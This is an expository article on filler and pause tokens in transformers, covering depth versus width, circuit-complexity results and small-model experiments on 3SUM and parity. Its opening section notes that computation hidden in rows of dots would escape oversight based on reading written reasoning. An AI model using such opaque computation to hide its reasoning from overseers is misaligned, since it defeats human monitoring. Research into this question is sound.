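# Filler and Pause Tokens: Experiments on Whether They Improve Transformer Performance

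## What pause and filler tokens are and what they add to a model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and computes how likely each token in that vocabulary is to come next. Filler tokens and pause tokens are placed between a question and the model's answer, and carry no information about the question. Filler tokens are ordinary tokens, such as dots or the numbers in a count, while pause tokens are special vocabulary entries that never occur in normal text and are used only to delay the output.

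Researchers study filler and pause tokens because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it takes in. Adding twenty dots before the answer therefore adds twenty tokens' worth of computation, and some models answer some problems more accurately with it. A reliable gain of this kind would be useful because dots are easy to add. It would also be a problem for anyone who supervises AI systems by reading their written reasoning, because a row of dots contains no reasoning to check.

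### Positions, layers and the causal rule

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts the token at each position in a sequence into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. The vector at a position after a given layer is called that position's hidden state at that layer.

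Each layer works in two stages. In the first, attention, a position collects a weighted mixture of information from other positions, with weights that the model computes afresh for each input. In the second, a small feed-forward network processes each position on its own. Both stages add their result to what the position already held, and the running sum is the position's residual stream. Write $h_k^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state of position $k$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_k^{(0)}$ for the vector it starts from. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

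$$a_k = h_k^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_k^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_k^{(\ell)} = a_k + \mathrm{FF}(a_k).$$

The list inside the attention term stops at $k$ because of the causal rule that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) implements this rule by setting the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of zero. Everything on the right-hand side of the formula comes from layer $\ell-1$ and the result belongs to layer $\ell$, so information can move from one position to another only by also moving up a layer.

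A transformer predicts the next token from one hidden state, the last layer's output at the last position. The model turns this state into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

A model's parameters are the numbers that define its attention and feed-forward stages. Pretraining sets them by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts them on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. The parameters stay fixed when people use the finished model, so worked examples in the prompt change only its input. Experimenters can add extra tokens during pretraining, fine-tuning or use, and the results vary considerably depending on which they choose.

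### Immediate answer, filler, chain of thought

The experiments compare three conditions, all of which appear in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024). A question put to large models in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) illustrates them: what is the age at which Mozart died, plus 93? In the immediate-answer condition, the model must produce 128 straight after the question. In the filler condition, the experimenter inserts, say, a hundred dots between the question and the answer. In the chain-of-thought condition, the model first writes something like "Mozart died at 35, and 35 plus 93 is 128", with each token it writes becoming input for the next.

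Uplift is a model's accuracy with the extra tokens minus its accuracy when it answers the same problems immediately. On questions like the Mozart one, DeepSeek V3, a large model whose parameters anyone can download, went from 54% to about 72% with 100 to 500 filler items, an uplift of 18 points. Uplift is a net figure, so it can hide changes in both directions. On a harder variant (the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon), the same model rose only from 21% to 24%, but filler changed about 9% of the answers from wrong to right, so it must also have changed a fair number from right to wrong.

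In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) use three controls to make the comparison fair. They test every condition on the same 1,000 problems, remove the filler from the worked examples too when they measure the baseline, and write "Answer:" into the model's output so that it can't reason visibly first. They don't attribute uplift to extra computation alone, because inserted tokens also shift the positions of everything after them and change where attention goes. Other experiments are needed to determine why the tokens helped.

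Usually the experimenter places the filler in the model's context, which is called prefilling, but models can sometimes write it themselves. Brauer and colleagues got Kimi K2.5, another downloadable model, to do so in 71% of attempts. They measured accuracy only on those attempts, which may favour the easier cases.

### What the extra positions add

A 4-layer transformer, the size Pfau and colleagues used, computes 10 hidden states per layer for a 10-token question, or 40 in all, and the answer comes from the tenth position after layer 4. If 20 dots follow the question, the model computes 30 hidden states per layer, or 120 in all, and the answer comes from the thirtieth position after layer 4. The amount of computation triples, but the number of layers stays the same. *Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the learned pause token, describes this as an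 increase in width, from $K$ parallel computations per layer to $K+M$, at an unchanged depth of $L$ layers.

The dots do not extend the depth because no dot can use another dot's final hidden state. For example, when the second dot (position 12) goes through layer 1, it can draw on the first dot (position 11) only as it was before any layer processed it. The first dot's hidden state after layer 3 can reach the second dot only in layer 4. Its state after layer 4 cannot reach any other position, since there is no fifth layer. Any path from the question through the dots to the answer therefore passes through at most four layers.

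In a chain of thought, the model chooses each written token from the top layer's hidden state, then processes that token through all four layers to choose the next, so each written token depends on the ones before it. With $M$ written tokens and $L$ layers, Goyal and colleagues put the number of steps that depend on one another at roughly $M \cdot L$, which here is 20 × 4 = 80. The pass over the question that selects the first token adds four more, for a total of 84.

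| Condition | Tokens between question and answer | Hidden states per layer | Layers in the longest dependent sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Filler or pause tokens | 20 | 30 | 4 |
| Chain of thought | 20 | 30 | 84 |

Does it matter who writes the dots? The only thing that travels from the top of the stack to the bottom is the choice of token. If the next token is going to be a dot whatever the hidden states contain, nothing travels, and a dot that the model generates adds no more depth than one that the experimenter typed. (A model free to decide how many dots to write could pass a little information through the number; a prefilled row closes that route.)

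Depth does increase slightly with length, because attention has to add up contributions from more positions. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures depth as the longest path of elementary operations between one readable token and the next. Its upper bound for Google's Gemma 3 27B is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ for a sequence of $T$ tokens. Going from 10 tokens to 30 therefore adds about 32 operations to a bound of more than 11,000, which is small enough to ignore.

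Pause tokens add arithmetic but, with enough hardware, almost no delay. Goyal and colleagues estimate that 10 pauses after a 100-token prompt add no more arithmetic to their 24-layer model than two extra layers would. A computer can process all the pauses in parallel with the prompt, whereas a chain of thought needs a separate pass through the model for each token.

The extra width can help with parallelizable tasks, which split into parts that the model can compute at the same time. In the tungsten question, the two look-ups don't depend on each other, and only the addition has to wait. In a serial task, each step needs the result of the step before. Brauer and colleagues include small systems of equations such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?", where the values have to be computed in order: 51, 102, 81, 243, 164. Adding positions does not shorten that sequence. A model with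 dozens of layers may still be able to complete it without writing out the steps, but it will have difficulty when the sequence is too long for its layers.

Written human reasoning is often serial in a stronger sense, because people choose each step based on the result of the last. Pfau and colleagues call this instance-adaptive chain of thought and argue that filler tokens cannot imitate it.

### Tokens that are easy to confuse

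A dot, a number in a count and a pause token each occupy a position and pass through the same layers, but they start from different vectors. The dot's vector comes from pretraining on ordinary text, where dots end sentences. Goyal and colleagues wanted a symbol with no meaning learned from ordinary text, so they added one new vocabulary entry, which enlarged their billion-parameter model by about one part in a million. Anyone can type dots into any model, but a pause token is of little use until training has shaped its vector.

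The starting vectors for a row of dots are identical except for position information, while those for a count vary from one position to the next. Lengths can also be misleading, because Brauer and colleagues count the dots or numbers they append rather than the tokens. A number such as "5" is two tokens in their set-up and a dot is one, so fifty numbers occupy more positions than fifty dots.

Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including lists of animals and the Fibonacci numbers. Each filler sequence was the same for every question, which guarantees that it carried no information about the problem. A repeated question does not meet this condition, but Pfau and colleagues still count it as filler because the copy contains nothing new. Repetition needs separate handling because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden states of a question's opening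 words therefore cannot reflect how the question ends, but the hidden states of the copy can, because the whole original comes before it. Any improvement from repetition thus combines the effects of extra positions and a second pass over the text.

Filler placed before the question cannot hold a partial result about it. Because attention is causal, the filler's hidden states in every layer depend only on what precedes them, so they are the same whatever the question is. Later positions can still attend to the filler, and its presence shifts the rest of the sequence. Brauer and colleagues tried this placement on their tasks and found no improvement.

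Two older results seem to contradict this, but in both models, tokens at the front could gather information from the tokens after them. *Memory Transformer* (Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues, 2020) put learned memory tokens in front of a translation model's input. With 20 of them, the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 24.65 to 25.58. Removing them from the trained model cut the score to 3.87. The part of the model that reads the source sentence has no causal rule, and it attends over the memory and the input together. Goyal and colleagues also tried pauses at the front on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and scored 44.0, against 36.4 without pauses and 55.9 with pauses at the end. In their fine-tuning, the model attends in both directions across the whole prompt, so a pause at the front can take in the question.

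The last technique that resembles filler looks the same in the output but works quite differently. Some designs feed a hidden state back into the model as input for the next position, without turning it into a token first. If that state comes from the top layer, information can again pass from the top of the stack to the bottom, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that serial depth then grows in proportion to the number of such steps. In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) built a version in which every position passes a second stream of numbers to the next, so that each filler token becomes one more step in a sequence. They fine-tuned this model and a standard transformer on the same data, with filler replacing part of the written reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the modified model rose from 21% with an immediate answer to 40% after about a thousand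 filler tokens. Across six benchmarks, the standard model lost about two points. The gain disappeared when they set the carried stream to zero at the filler positions. The experiment used a single training run, but it illustrates how the same filler tokens can add depth in the modified architecture while adding only width in a standard transformer.

Pfau and colleagues concluded in 2024 that filler tokens help standard transformers only on parallelizable tasks, and only after dense supervision, meaning training data with a correct target for each intermediate step of a parallel solution. They trained small transformers on two constructed puzzles, so the conclusion still needs testing on larger models and other tasks.

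## Which problems extra tokens can help with in principle

Pfau and colleagues argue that a polynomial number of filler tokens cannot take a transformer outside TC0, a class of highly parallel problems, but probably lets it solve more of the problems inside that class. Theorists have since proved sharper versions of both claims. All of these results concern expressivity, which is whether some setting of a transformer's parameters computes a solution, not whether training would find that setting.

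### AC0 and TC0

Complexity theorists define AC0 and TC0 using circuits. A circuit passes a string of bits through gates, each of which takes some bits as input and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on each other's outputs can run at the same time, so depth roughly measures how long the computation takes with unlimited hardware.

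A circuit can check whether a string of four bits contains two 1s in a row by using three AND gates, one for each neighbouring pair, and an OR gate that combines their outputs. For $n$ bits it needs $n-1$ AND gates and one OR gate, so it grows with the input but still has only two layers of gates. AC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits like this, built from AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. Their depth stays the same however long the input is, and their size is polynomial, which means it grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$.

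Counting is not in AC0. The standard example is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with depth $\ell$ needs a number of gates exponential in $n^{1/(\ell-1)}$ to compute the parity of a string of length $n$. For any fixed depth, that number grows faster than every polynomial in $n$.

TC0 adds threshold gates, which output 1 if the number of 1s among their inputs reaches a set value. (The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* uses majority gates, which check whether more than half the inputs are 1, and this gives the same class.) With threshold gates, parity takes two layers, however long the input is. For the string 1011, gate $j$ in the first layer tests whether at least $j$ of the bits are 1. Three of them are, so gates 1 to 4 output 1, 1, 1, 0. A final gate adds these outputs with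 alternating signs, $1-1+1-0=1$, and a result of 1 means the count is odd. For 1001, the first layer gives 1, 1, 0, 0, and the sum is $1-1+0-0=0$, so the count is even. For $n$ bits, the circuit has $n+1$ gates.

A transformer resembles a constant-depth circuit because it has a fixed number of layers and processes all positions in a layer in parallel.

### Why filler tokens stay inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce everything a transformer computes in a single pass, which places such computation in the class TC0. Pfau and colleagues point out that the proof also covers filler, because filler only makes the input longer. For example, suppose the circuit for a transformer on $m$ tokens has $m^3$ gates, and $n^2$ dots follow a question of $n$ tokens. Then $m = n + n^2 \le 2n^2$, so the circuit has at most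 $8n^6$ gates. Its size is still polynomial in $n$ and its depth is unchanged, so the transformer with filler remains in TC0.

Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that some common reasoning problems lie outside TC0, meaning that no constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size can solve them. Pfau and colleagues list three: composing permutations, evaluating a logical formula with many nested brackets, and determining whether a path joins two points in a network (graph connectivity). If these problems do lie outside TC0, no polynomial number of dots will let a transformer solve them at every length, but a long enough chain of thought will.

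### One position for each combination

The argument that filler helps inside TC0 relies on quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every" in logical statements. Pfau and colleagues use the example of 3SUM, which asks whether a list contains three items that add up to zero. In logical form, this is "there is an $x$, a $y$ and a $z$ such that $x+y+z=0$", which has three nested quantifiers. A list of $n$ items contains on the order of $n^3$ triples, but an attention layer compares only about $n^2$ pairs of positions. Pfau and colleagues therefore expect a transformer that answers immediately to run out of capacity on long lists, though they present this as a heuristic and do not prove it.

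With $n^3$ filler tokens, the transformer has one position for every triple of items in a list of length $n$. For a list of 10 items, numbered 0 to 9, that means 1,000 filler tokens, numbered 0 to 999. At token 472, the transformer can test whether items 4, 7 and 2 add up to zero. All 1,000 tests can run in parallel, and the answer position only has to check whether any of them succeeded. In general, $n^k$ filler tokens cover every combination of $k$ items.

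This recipe uses more dots than 3SUM needs. About $n^2$ are enough, because each dot can hold the sum of one pair, and one attention step can then search the list for a third item that completes the triple.

Each dot has to work out its own combination from its place in the row, as dot 472 does above, and this takes remainder arithmetic on position numbers. Pfau and colleagues were not sure that a transformer with standard position information could do this arithmetic at every length, so the argument had a gap. They also left open whether transformers with filler can solve all the problems in TC0, or even all those in AC0.

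Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, studied an idealised transformer whose attention averages over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. They proved that, with polynomially many padding (filler) tokens, such transformers recognise exactly the languages in TC0. Their proof uses a logic that can define every language in TC0 and that has a quantifier meaning "for most pairs" as well as "there is" and "for every".

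As in the 3SUM example, the transformer keeps one padding position for each assignment of values to the variables. To evaluate "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that...", the position for a particular $x$ and $y$ first stores whether the condition holds for them. In the next layer, it attends to all positions with the same $x$ and obtains the fraction where the condition holds. "There is" is true if this fraction exceeds $1/(2n)$, meaning the condition holds in at least one case, and "for every" is true if the fraction exceeds $(2n-1)/(2n)$, meaning it holds in all of them. Each level of nesting takes one layer, and the number of different variables determines how many padding positions the model needs. Extra positions therefore let the model evaluate statements with more variables, but not statements with more levels of nesting than it has layers.

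### Pause tokens as gates and wires

Independently of this route through logic, London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, built circuits directly into transformers with ordinary softmax attention, in which every position receives some weight. They considered two levels of precision, which is the number of bits the model uses for each number it stores. At constant precision this number stays the same for inputs of any length. At logarithmic precision it grows in proportion to $\log n$, so that doubling the input adds a fixed number of bits. In both cases the hidden-state vectors have a length proportional to $\log n$, which is enough to give every position its own label. (Theorists call this logarithmic width, a different quantity from the number of parallel computations that pauses add.)

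At constant precision, transformers with polynomially many pause tokens compute exactly the problems in AC0. The proof assigns one pause token to each gate of a circuit and one to each wire. The circuit for "($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR $x_3$" has two gates with two wires running into each, so the transformer reads three input bits followed by six pause tokens. The position vectors encode the wiring, because they determine which earlier positions each pause attends to. On the input 1, 1, 0, the computation runs as follows:

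1. In layer 1, the two wire positions of the AND gate copy $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the feed-forward stage flips both values from 1 to 0.
2. In layer 2, the position of the AND gate averages its two wires and outputs 1 only if the result is zero. Here it is zero, so the gate outputs 1.
3. In layer 3, the wire positions of the OR gate copy the 1 from the AND gate and the 0 from $x_3$.
4. In layer 4, the position of the OR gate averages these and outputs 1, because the result is above zero.

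Each circuit layer requires two transformer layers, regardless of how many gates it contains. Causal masking does not prevent this, because every pause token comes after the positions it uses.

A gate may have thousands of inputs, and if the transformer averages them with few bits per number, each input's share could round to zero. London and Kanade avoid this by assuming saturation arithmetic, in which a total that grows too large stays at the highest value the model can represent. They consider this a reasonable approximation to heavily compressed neural networks, but the exact match with AC0 depends on it. If numbers wrap around instead, a transformer with pause tokens can still compute everything in AC0, along with some functions outside it.

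### What transformers lack without pauses

To show that pause tokens add something, London and Kanade also had to prove that transformers without them cannot compute every function in AC0. Without pauses, a transformer has only $n$ positions, and a circuit whose size is some fixed power of $n$ can reproduce it. AC0 allows every power of $n$, and for any fixed power it contains functions that need larger circuits. The transformer without pauses cannot compute those functions. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives the same size limit as the reason theorists find padding useful.

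The proof shows that such functions exist but does not identify a familiar task among them. It also applies only to non-uniform models, which may have unrelated parameters for each input length. This assumption is so generous that a non-uniform family of circuits can "solve" problems no computer program can, because its designer may build the correct answer for each input length into the circuit.

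Uniform models are more realistic because one efficient procedure must generate the parameters for every input length $n$. For these models, London and Kanade proved an advantage only for transformers with a fixed number of layers and quasi-polynomially many pause tokens, of the form $2^{(\log n)^c}$. With $c=2$ and base-2 logarithms, an input of 1,000 tokens would need about $10^{30}$ pause tokens, compared with a million for $n^2$.

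At logarithmic precision, a pause position has enough bits to tell an average of 499 out of 1,000 from one of 500 out of 1,000. It can therefore act as a threshold gate instead of only checking whether any of its inputs is 1, and transformers with polynomially many pauses can compute exactly the problems in TC0. London and Kanade could not show that models without pauses are weaker in this setting, because a proof would need a TC0 problem that provably requires very large threshold circuits. The best known lower bounds on the number of wires grow only slightly faster than $n$, while a circuit that imitates attention already needs about $n^2$ wires.

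This matters for judging the title of London and Kanade's paper, because they prove the increase only for constant precision, which doesn't describe most language models. Twenty bits can distinguish a million different counts, so they treat an ordinary 32-bit model as having at least logarithmic precision for any realistic input. Compressing a model's parameters to a few bits doesn't necessarily change this, since the transformer can still reach TC0 if its hidden states keep their precision. The claim that pause tokens increase what a typical large model can express is therefore still a plausible conjecture.

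### Results that hold across designs

The 2025 theorems describe somewhat different transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of parameters for all input lengths and a simplified form of attention, while London and Kanade use softmax and let the model grow with the input. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves that with polynomial padding, the class of solvable problems depends on precision and depth, but not on the type of attention. The length of the hidden-state vectors doesn't matter either, as long as each hidden state has at least about $\log n$ bits in total, enough to tell the positions apart. Raising the precision beyond logarithmic doesn't enlarge this class.

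Depth matters even with extra tokens. London and Kanade proved that for any number of layers, some larger number lets a constant-precision transformer compute more, even if both models have polynomially many pause tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. With polynomial padding and about $(\log n)^d$ repetitions, these transformers recognise exactly TC$^d$, the class of problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to $(\log n)^d$ can solve.

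A model can use padding and looping together to solve graph connectivity. Padding gives it a position for each pair of points, where it can record whether a short path joins them. Each loop can then join two known paths end to end, doubling the length covered, so ten loops are enough for a network of about 1,000 points. The loops have to run in order because each one builds on the paths found in the one before.

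| Precision | Extra positions | Layers | Problems the transformer can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | Fixed | Fewer than AC0 (proved for non-uniform models) |
| Constant | Polynomial | Fixed | Exactly AC0 |
| Logarithmic | None | Fixed | Part or all of TC0; not known which |
| Logarithmic | Polynomial | Fixed | Exactly TC0 |
| Logarithmic | Polynomial | A block repeated about $(\log n)^d$ times | Exactly TC$^d$ |

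Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers without padding cannot solve every problem in AC0 or TC0 if the size of each hidden state grows only in proportion to $\log n$. Their results also assume fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, and they warn that the limits may not apply to the floating-point numbers that real models generally use.

### Training small models on parity

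London and Kanade also tested whether a small transformer could learn to use pauses. They chose parity because the circuit for it needs many gates that each take the whole input. In a causal transformer without pauses, only the last position can attend to every bit. That position can average the bits in one step, but it must then compute by itself whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and the correct answer flips each time that number rises by one. With $n$ pauses after the input, pause $j$ only has to check whether at least $j$ bits are 1, and the last position can combine the results.

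They trained models with 2 layers, 4 attention heads per layer and 32-dimensional hidden states. The inputs were random strings of 20, 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 bits, with 500,000 training strings and 50,000 test strings for each length. They compared a causal model that answered immediately, a causal model with as many pauses as input bits, and a non-causal model that answered immediately but let every position see the whole string. They trained each version three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

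None of the models beat chance at any length when trained only on the final answer. London and Kanade therefore added dense supervision, which they call hints. In the pause model, the target at pause $j$ was whether the string contained at least $j$ ones, which is what the first layer of the circuit computes. The non-causal model received the same targets at its input positions. The causal model without pauses could not use those targets, so its target at each position was the parity of the bits up to that point.

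With hints, the causal model that answered immediately fell to chance (50%) once the strings reached 100 bits. The model without the causal rule stayed close to perfect until 200 bits, which supports the idea that the causal rule was the main obstacle. The model with pauses did better than the one without the causal rule, even though both had $n$ positions that could see every bit. London and Kanade suggest that separate positions for intermediate results make it easier to route information, because the input positions don't also have to hold those results.

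The two causal models had different hints as well as different numbers of positions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the extra positions. The parity of every prefix of the string may be harder to learn than a row of thresholds. The experiment does show that a very small causal transformer can learn a parallel solution from pauses if its training spells out that solution, but it does not show that parity is impossible without pauses. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) discusses ways to build a transformer that computes parity without them. Some of these rely on design choices that standard gradient training cannot use, and the paper notes that nobody knows whether a single layer could be enough.

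### From expressible to useful

A polynomial number of extra positions can be far too many to use. A problem with 100 items needs 10,000 positions if the model keeps one for every pair, and a million if it keeps one for every triple. Attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so a million positions require about half a trillion comparisons in every layer. Real models also have a maximum input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* gives 256,000 tokens as an example. At that limit, a model that keeps one position per triple can handle a little over 60 items.

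Solutions tailored to a task can need far fewer extra tokens than the general constructions. Building the parity circuit from London and Kanade's wires and gates would take $(n+1)^2$ pauses, or 90,601 for a 300-bit string, but their experiment used 300. Svete and colleagues note that the existing proofs do not establish the least padding a given problem needs. The theorems therefore do not predict how much a model should gain from the hundred or so dots that experimenters typically add.

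These theorems also cannot settle whether filler dots help on short questions, because classes like AC0 describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Any problem whose inputs have a maximum length is in AC0, since a circuit can use one AND gate for each input whose answer is "yes" and join them all with an OR gate. This is true even of serial problems such as evaluating a long formula. The theorems are therefore consistent with a model gaining from filler on short serial problems, and with it gaining nothing on a parallelizable problem well inside TC0.

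Even where an efficient solution exists, training may not find it. In the constructions, a designer writes a circuit for one known problem into the position vectors. A language model has to use the same parameters for every question, so its dots would have to do different computations for different questions. London and Kanade do not prove whether gradient training can find their solutions. They observe that pauses helped in their own experiment and in that of Pfau and colleagues only when the training data included explicit parallel steps.

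Transformers cannot always learn the functions they can express. Parity is in TC0, and two layers of threshold gates compute it, but *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers cannot learn it once inputs are long enough. The proof shows that, for such inputs, a transformer with random initial parameters almost certainly has many strings on which flipping any single bit leaves its output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, because every flip changes the answer.

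A transformer can also fail to learn a problem on inputs far shorter than those it could handle in principle. Pfau and colleagues cite a rough calculation by Sanford and colleagues that a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM on lists of up to 10,000 items without filler. Pfau and colleagues consider this figure unrealistic because it ignores what a model can learn. In their experiments, a model with 34 million parameters did worse without filler than with it on lists of about a dozen items.

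## Small models that solve 3SUM only with filler tokens

Pfau and colleagues trained 34-million-parameter models on two constructed tasks, 3SUM and 2SUM-Transform. Earlier tests had found no gain from filler when commercial models answered standard question sets, either because the models could not use filler or because the questions did not involve computation that filler could help with. A constructed task rules out the second explanation, because its designer knows in advance which parallel computation the extra positions could carry out.

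### The 3SUM task

Each input is a list of tuples, which here are short rows of digits. The correct answer is True if three different tuples in the list add up to zero modulo 10 in every digit, and False otherwise. Adding modulo 10 means keeping only the last digit of each sum, so 7 + 5 gives 2, 7 + 3 gives 0, and nothing carries over to the neighbouring digit. For tuples $x_0,\dots,x_n$, the question is whether there are distinct $i$, $j$ and $k$ with

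$$x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv \mathbf{0} \pmod{10}.$$

The length of a problem is the number of tuples, and its dimension is the number of digits in each.

Pfau and colleagues give the example A05 B75 C22 D13, which has length 4 and dimension 2. The letters mark each tuple's place in the list. One way to solve it is to add every pair of tuples and look for a third that brings the total to zero.

| Pair | Sum | Third tuple needed | In the list? |
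|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 70 | 30 | No |
| A + C | 27 | 83 | No |
| A + D | 18 | 92 | No |
| B + C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
| B + D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

The last three rows are all matches for the same triple, B, C and D, whose digits add up to 10 in each position, so the answer is True. The chain of thought that Pfau and colleagues wrote for this problem lists the six pairs and their sums in the same order, but replaces the sum 35 with the letter B to mark the match. It doesn't mark the other two matches, but one is enough to show that the answer is True.

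Working with pairs saves a lot of effort on longer lists. A list of 12 tuples contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs.

A transformer could run this method on a row of six dots, one for each pair. The dot for C + D would work as follows:

1. In one layer, the dot attends to C and D. Attention returns a mixture of their two vectors, and the feed-forward stage turns the mixture into the digit sum 35.
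2. In the next layer, the dot searches the list for 75 and finds it at B. The letter labels allow it to exclude C and D themselves, since the three tuples must be different.
3. In a later layer, the answer position attends to all the dots and outputs True if any of them holds a match.

The other five dots do the same for their own pairs at the same time.

### Training with and without dots

Pfau and colleagues scaled down the design of Llama, Meta's family of language models, to 4 layers, 6 attention heads and hidden states of 384 numbers. They trained the model from random parameters on 10 million lists, so it learned only from the puzzle data. They tested it on 2,000 lists and reported each run's best score across epochs (passes through the training data).

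The models with filler trained on an even mixture of two formats. Half of the examples had the written pair sums, which are the dense supervision, between the list and the answer. The other half had a row of dots in their place. The test used only the dot format.

Pfau and colleagues shortened these chains to save computing time. They kept one letter from each pair and one digit from each sum, chosen at random, so the example above becomes "A 7 C 2 D 1 B 9 D 8 C B". Each pair therefore takes two tokens.

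| Length experiment | With filler | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Half written pair sums, half dots | Lists with immediate answers only |
| Epochs | 5 | 25 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Gradient clipping | 1 | 0.5 |

Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, and gradient clipping caps the size of each update. Pfau and colleagues made both stricter for the immediate-answer runs because those runs were unstable under the original settings.

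With three-digit tuples, the models with filler dots and the models that answered immediately both learned the task at length 6. The gap widened as the lists grew, and at length 12 the model with dots scored 100% while the immediate-answer model scored 66%.

Pfau and colleagues call the immediate-answer model's 66% near-random, but whether it is depends on how many of the lists contained a match. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reran the set-up with data in which half of the lists were meant to contain one. If the original data had the same balance, guessing would score 50%, so the immediate-answer model had learned something, though far from a full solution.

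The gap at length 12 required sequences of more than 150 tokens. Pfau and colleagues worried that a large model, with tens or hundreds of layers, might need impractically long rows of dots before filler made any difference. They therefore also made the problems harder by adding digits to each tuple, which leaves the number of pairs, and so the number of dots, unchanged. A gap appeared at length 8 once the tuples had six digits, and at length 10 once they had three.

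Because even a small model needed six-digit tuples before dots helped on a short list, they predicted that adding integers would be too simple a task for dots to help a large model, although some natural-language tasks might be complex enough.

The baseline in the length-8 experiment is hard to interpret because Pfau and colleagues describe it in two ways. In one, the model trained on a mixture of chains of thought and immediate answers. In the other, it trained on dots and instance-adaptive chains of thought, and was tested with dots. If the second description is right, the baseline had the same extra positions as the model it was compared with, and the gap between them measures the effect of the training data.

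### Whether the dots hold the work

A model could score 100% in the filler condition without using the dots, for example if the written pair sums in its training data had taught it a better way to answer. To test whether a model used the dots, Pfau and colleagues took one trained on lists of 14 three-digit tuples with 184 dots, froze everything except the last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots, separately for each number of dots.

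Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This improvement is hard to attribute to the retrained last layer, because the answer position attends to the hidden states that the frozen layers produced at the dots, and anything the last layer computes at a dot cannot affect the answer. An extra dot can therefore help only if its frozen hidden state already contains useful information.

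Pfau and colleagues ran a control to check whether the retrained layer was making its own use of the dots. They repeated the test on a model trained with dots on an easy version of the task (lists of 10 single digits), which another model had solved perfectly without dots. The retrained layer reached 100% accuracy with only 2% of the dots, the smallest share they tried. This kind of retraining therefore does not always produce the steady rise seen on the harder lists.

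The number of dots the model needed roughly fits the pair-sum method. A list of 14 tuples has 91 pairs, so one dot per pair would use 91 of the 184 dots, and the model came close to full accuracy with about 110. It had more dots than it needed because the written chains had two tokens per pair, or 182 in total.

The model probably did not copy the layout of the written chain exactly. If each pair kept its two positions, the first 110 dots would cover only the first 55 pairs, which are all the pairs that include A, B, C, D or E. The model would then miss any match among the other nine tuples, which form 84 of the 364 possible triples. If half the lists were True and each True list had one match, accuracy would be about 88%. The reported 98% suggests that the model fitted the pairs more tightly into the early dots, although the retrained layer may also have learned to compensate.

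Bharadwaj looked for the intermediate results directly with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from any layer into the token the model would predict if it stopped there. In the first two layers, the predictions at the dots were mostly numbers from the written solution. Dots started to appear among the top predictions in layer 3 and dominated in layer 4, where the numbers often ranked second. When he had the model output its highest-ranked non-dot token instead of each dot, the solution steps reappeared and the final answers stayed the same.

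This is weaker evidence than the frozen-model test. Pfau and colleagues' models needed no dots for lists of six tuples, and Bharadwaj's lists had only seven, so his model may not have relied on the dots. Half of his training examples also contained written solutions, so the model could easily rank the written token second behind the dot, and forcing it to output that token returns it to a format it was trained on. A commenter on Bharadwaj's forum post about the experiment, *understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, points out that replacing each written token with exactly one dot does little to make the model change how it computes.

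### 2SUM-Transform

The second task needs fewer extra tokens, and its difficulty is instead that the question becomes clear only at the end of the input. It is based on 2SUM, which asks how many pairs of tuples in a list add up to zero modulo 10. A standard transformer can solve 2SUM in one pass, so Pfau and colleagues shifted every digit by a random offset and ended the list with a token that identifies the set of offsets. They drew ten sets in advance and chose one at random for each problem.

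Suppose the original list is 32, 78, 41. The first two tuples add up to zero, so the answer is 1. With the offsets 15, 40 and 93, the model receives 47, 18, 34 and then the token for that set of offsets. To find the answer, it has to subtract the offsets before it compares any tuples.

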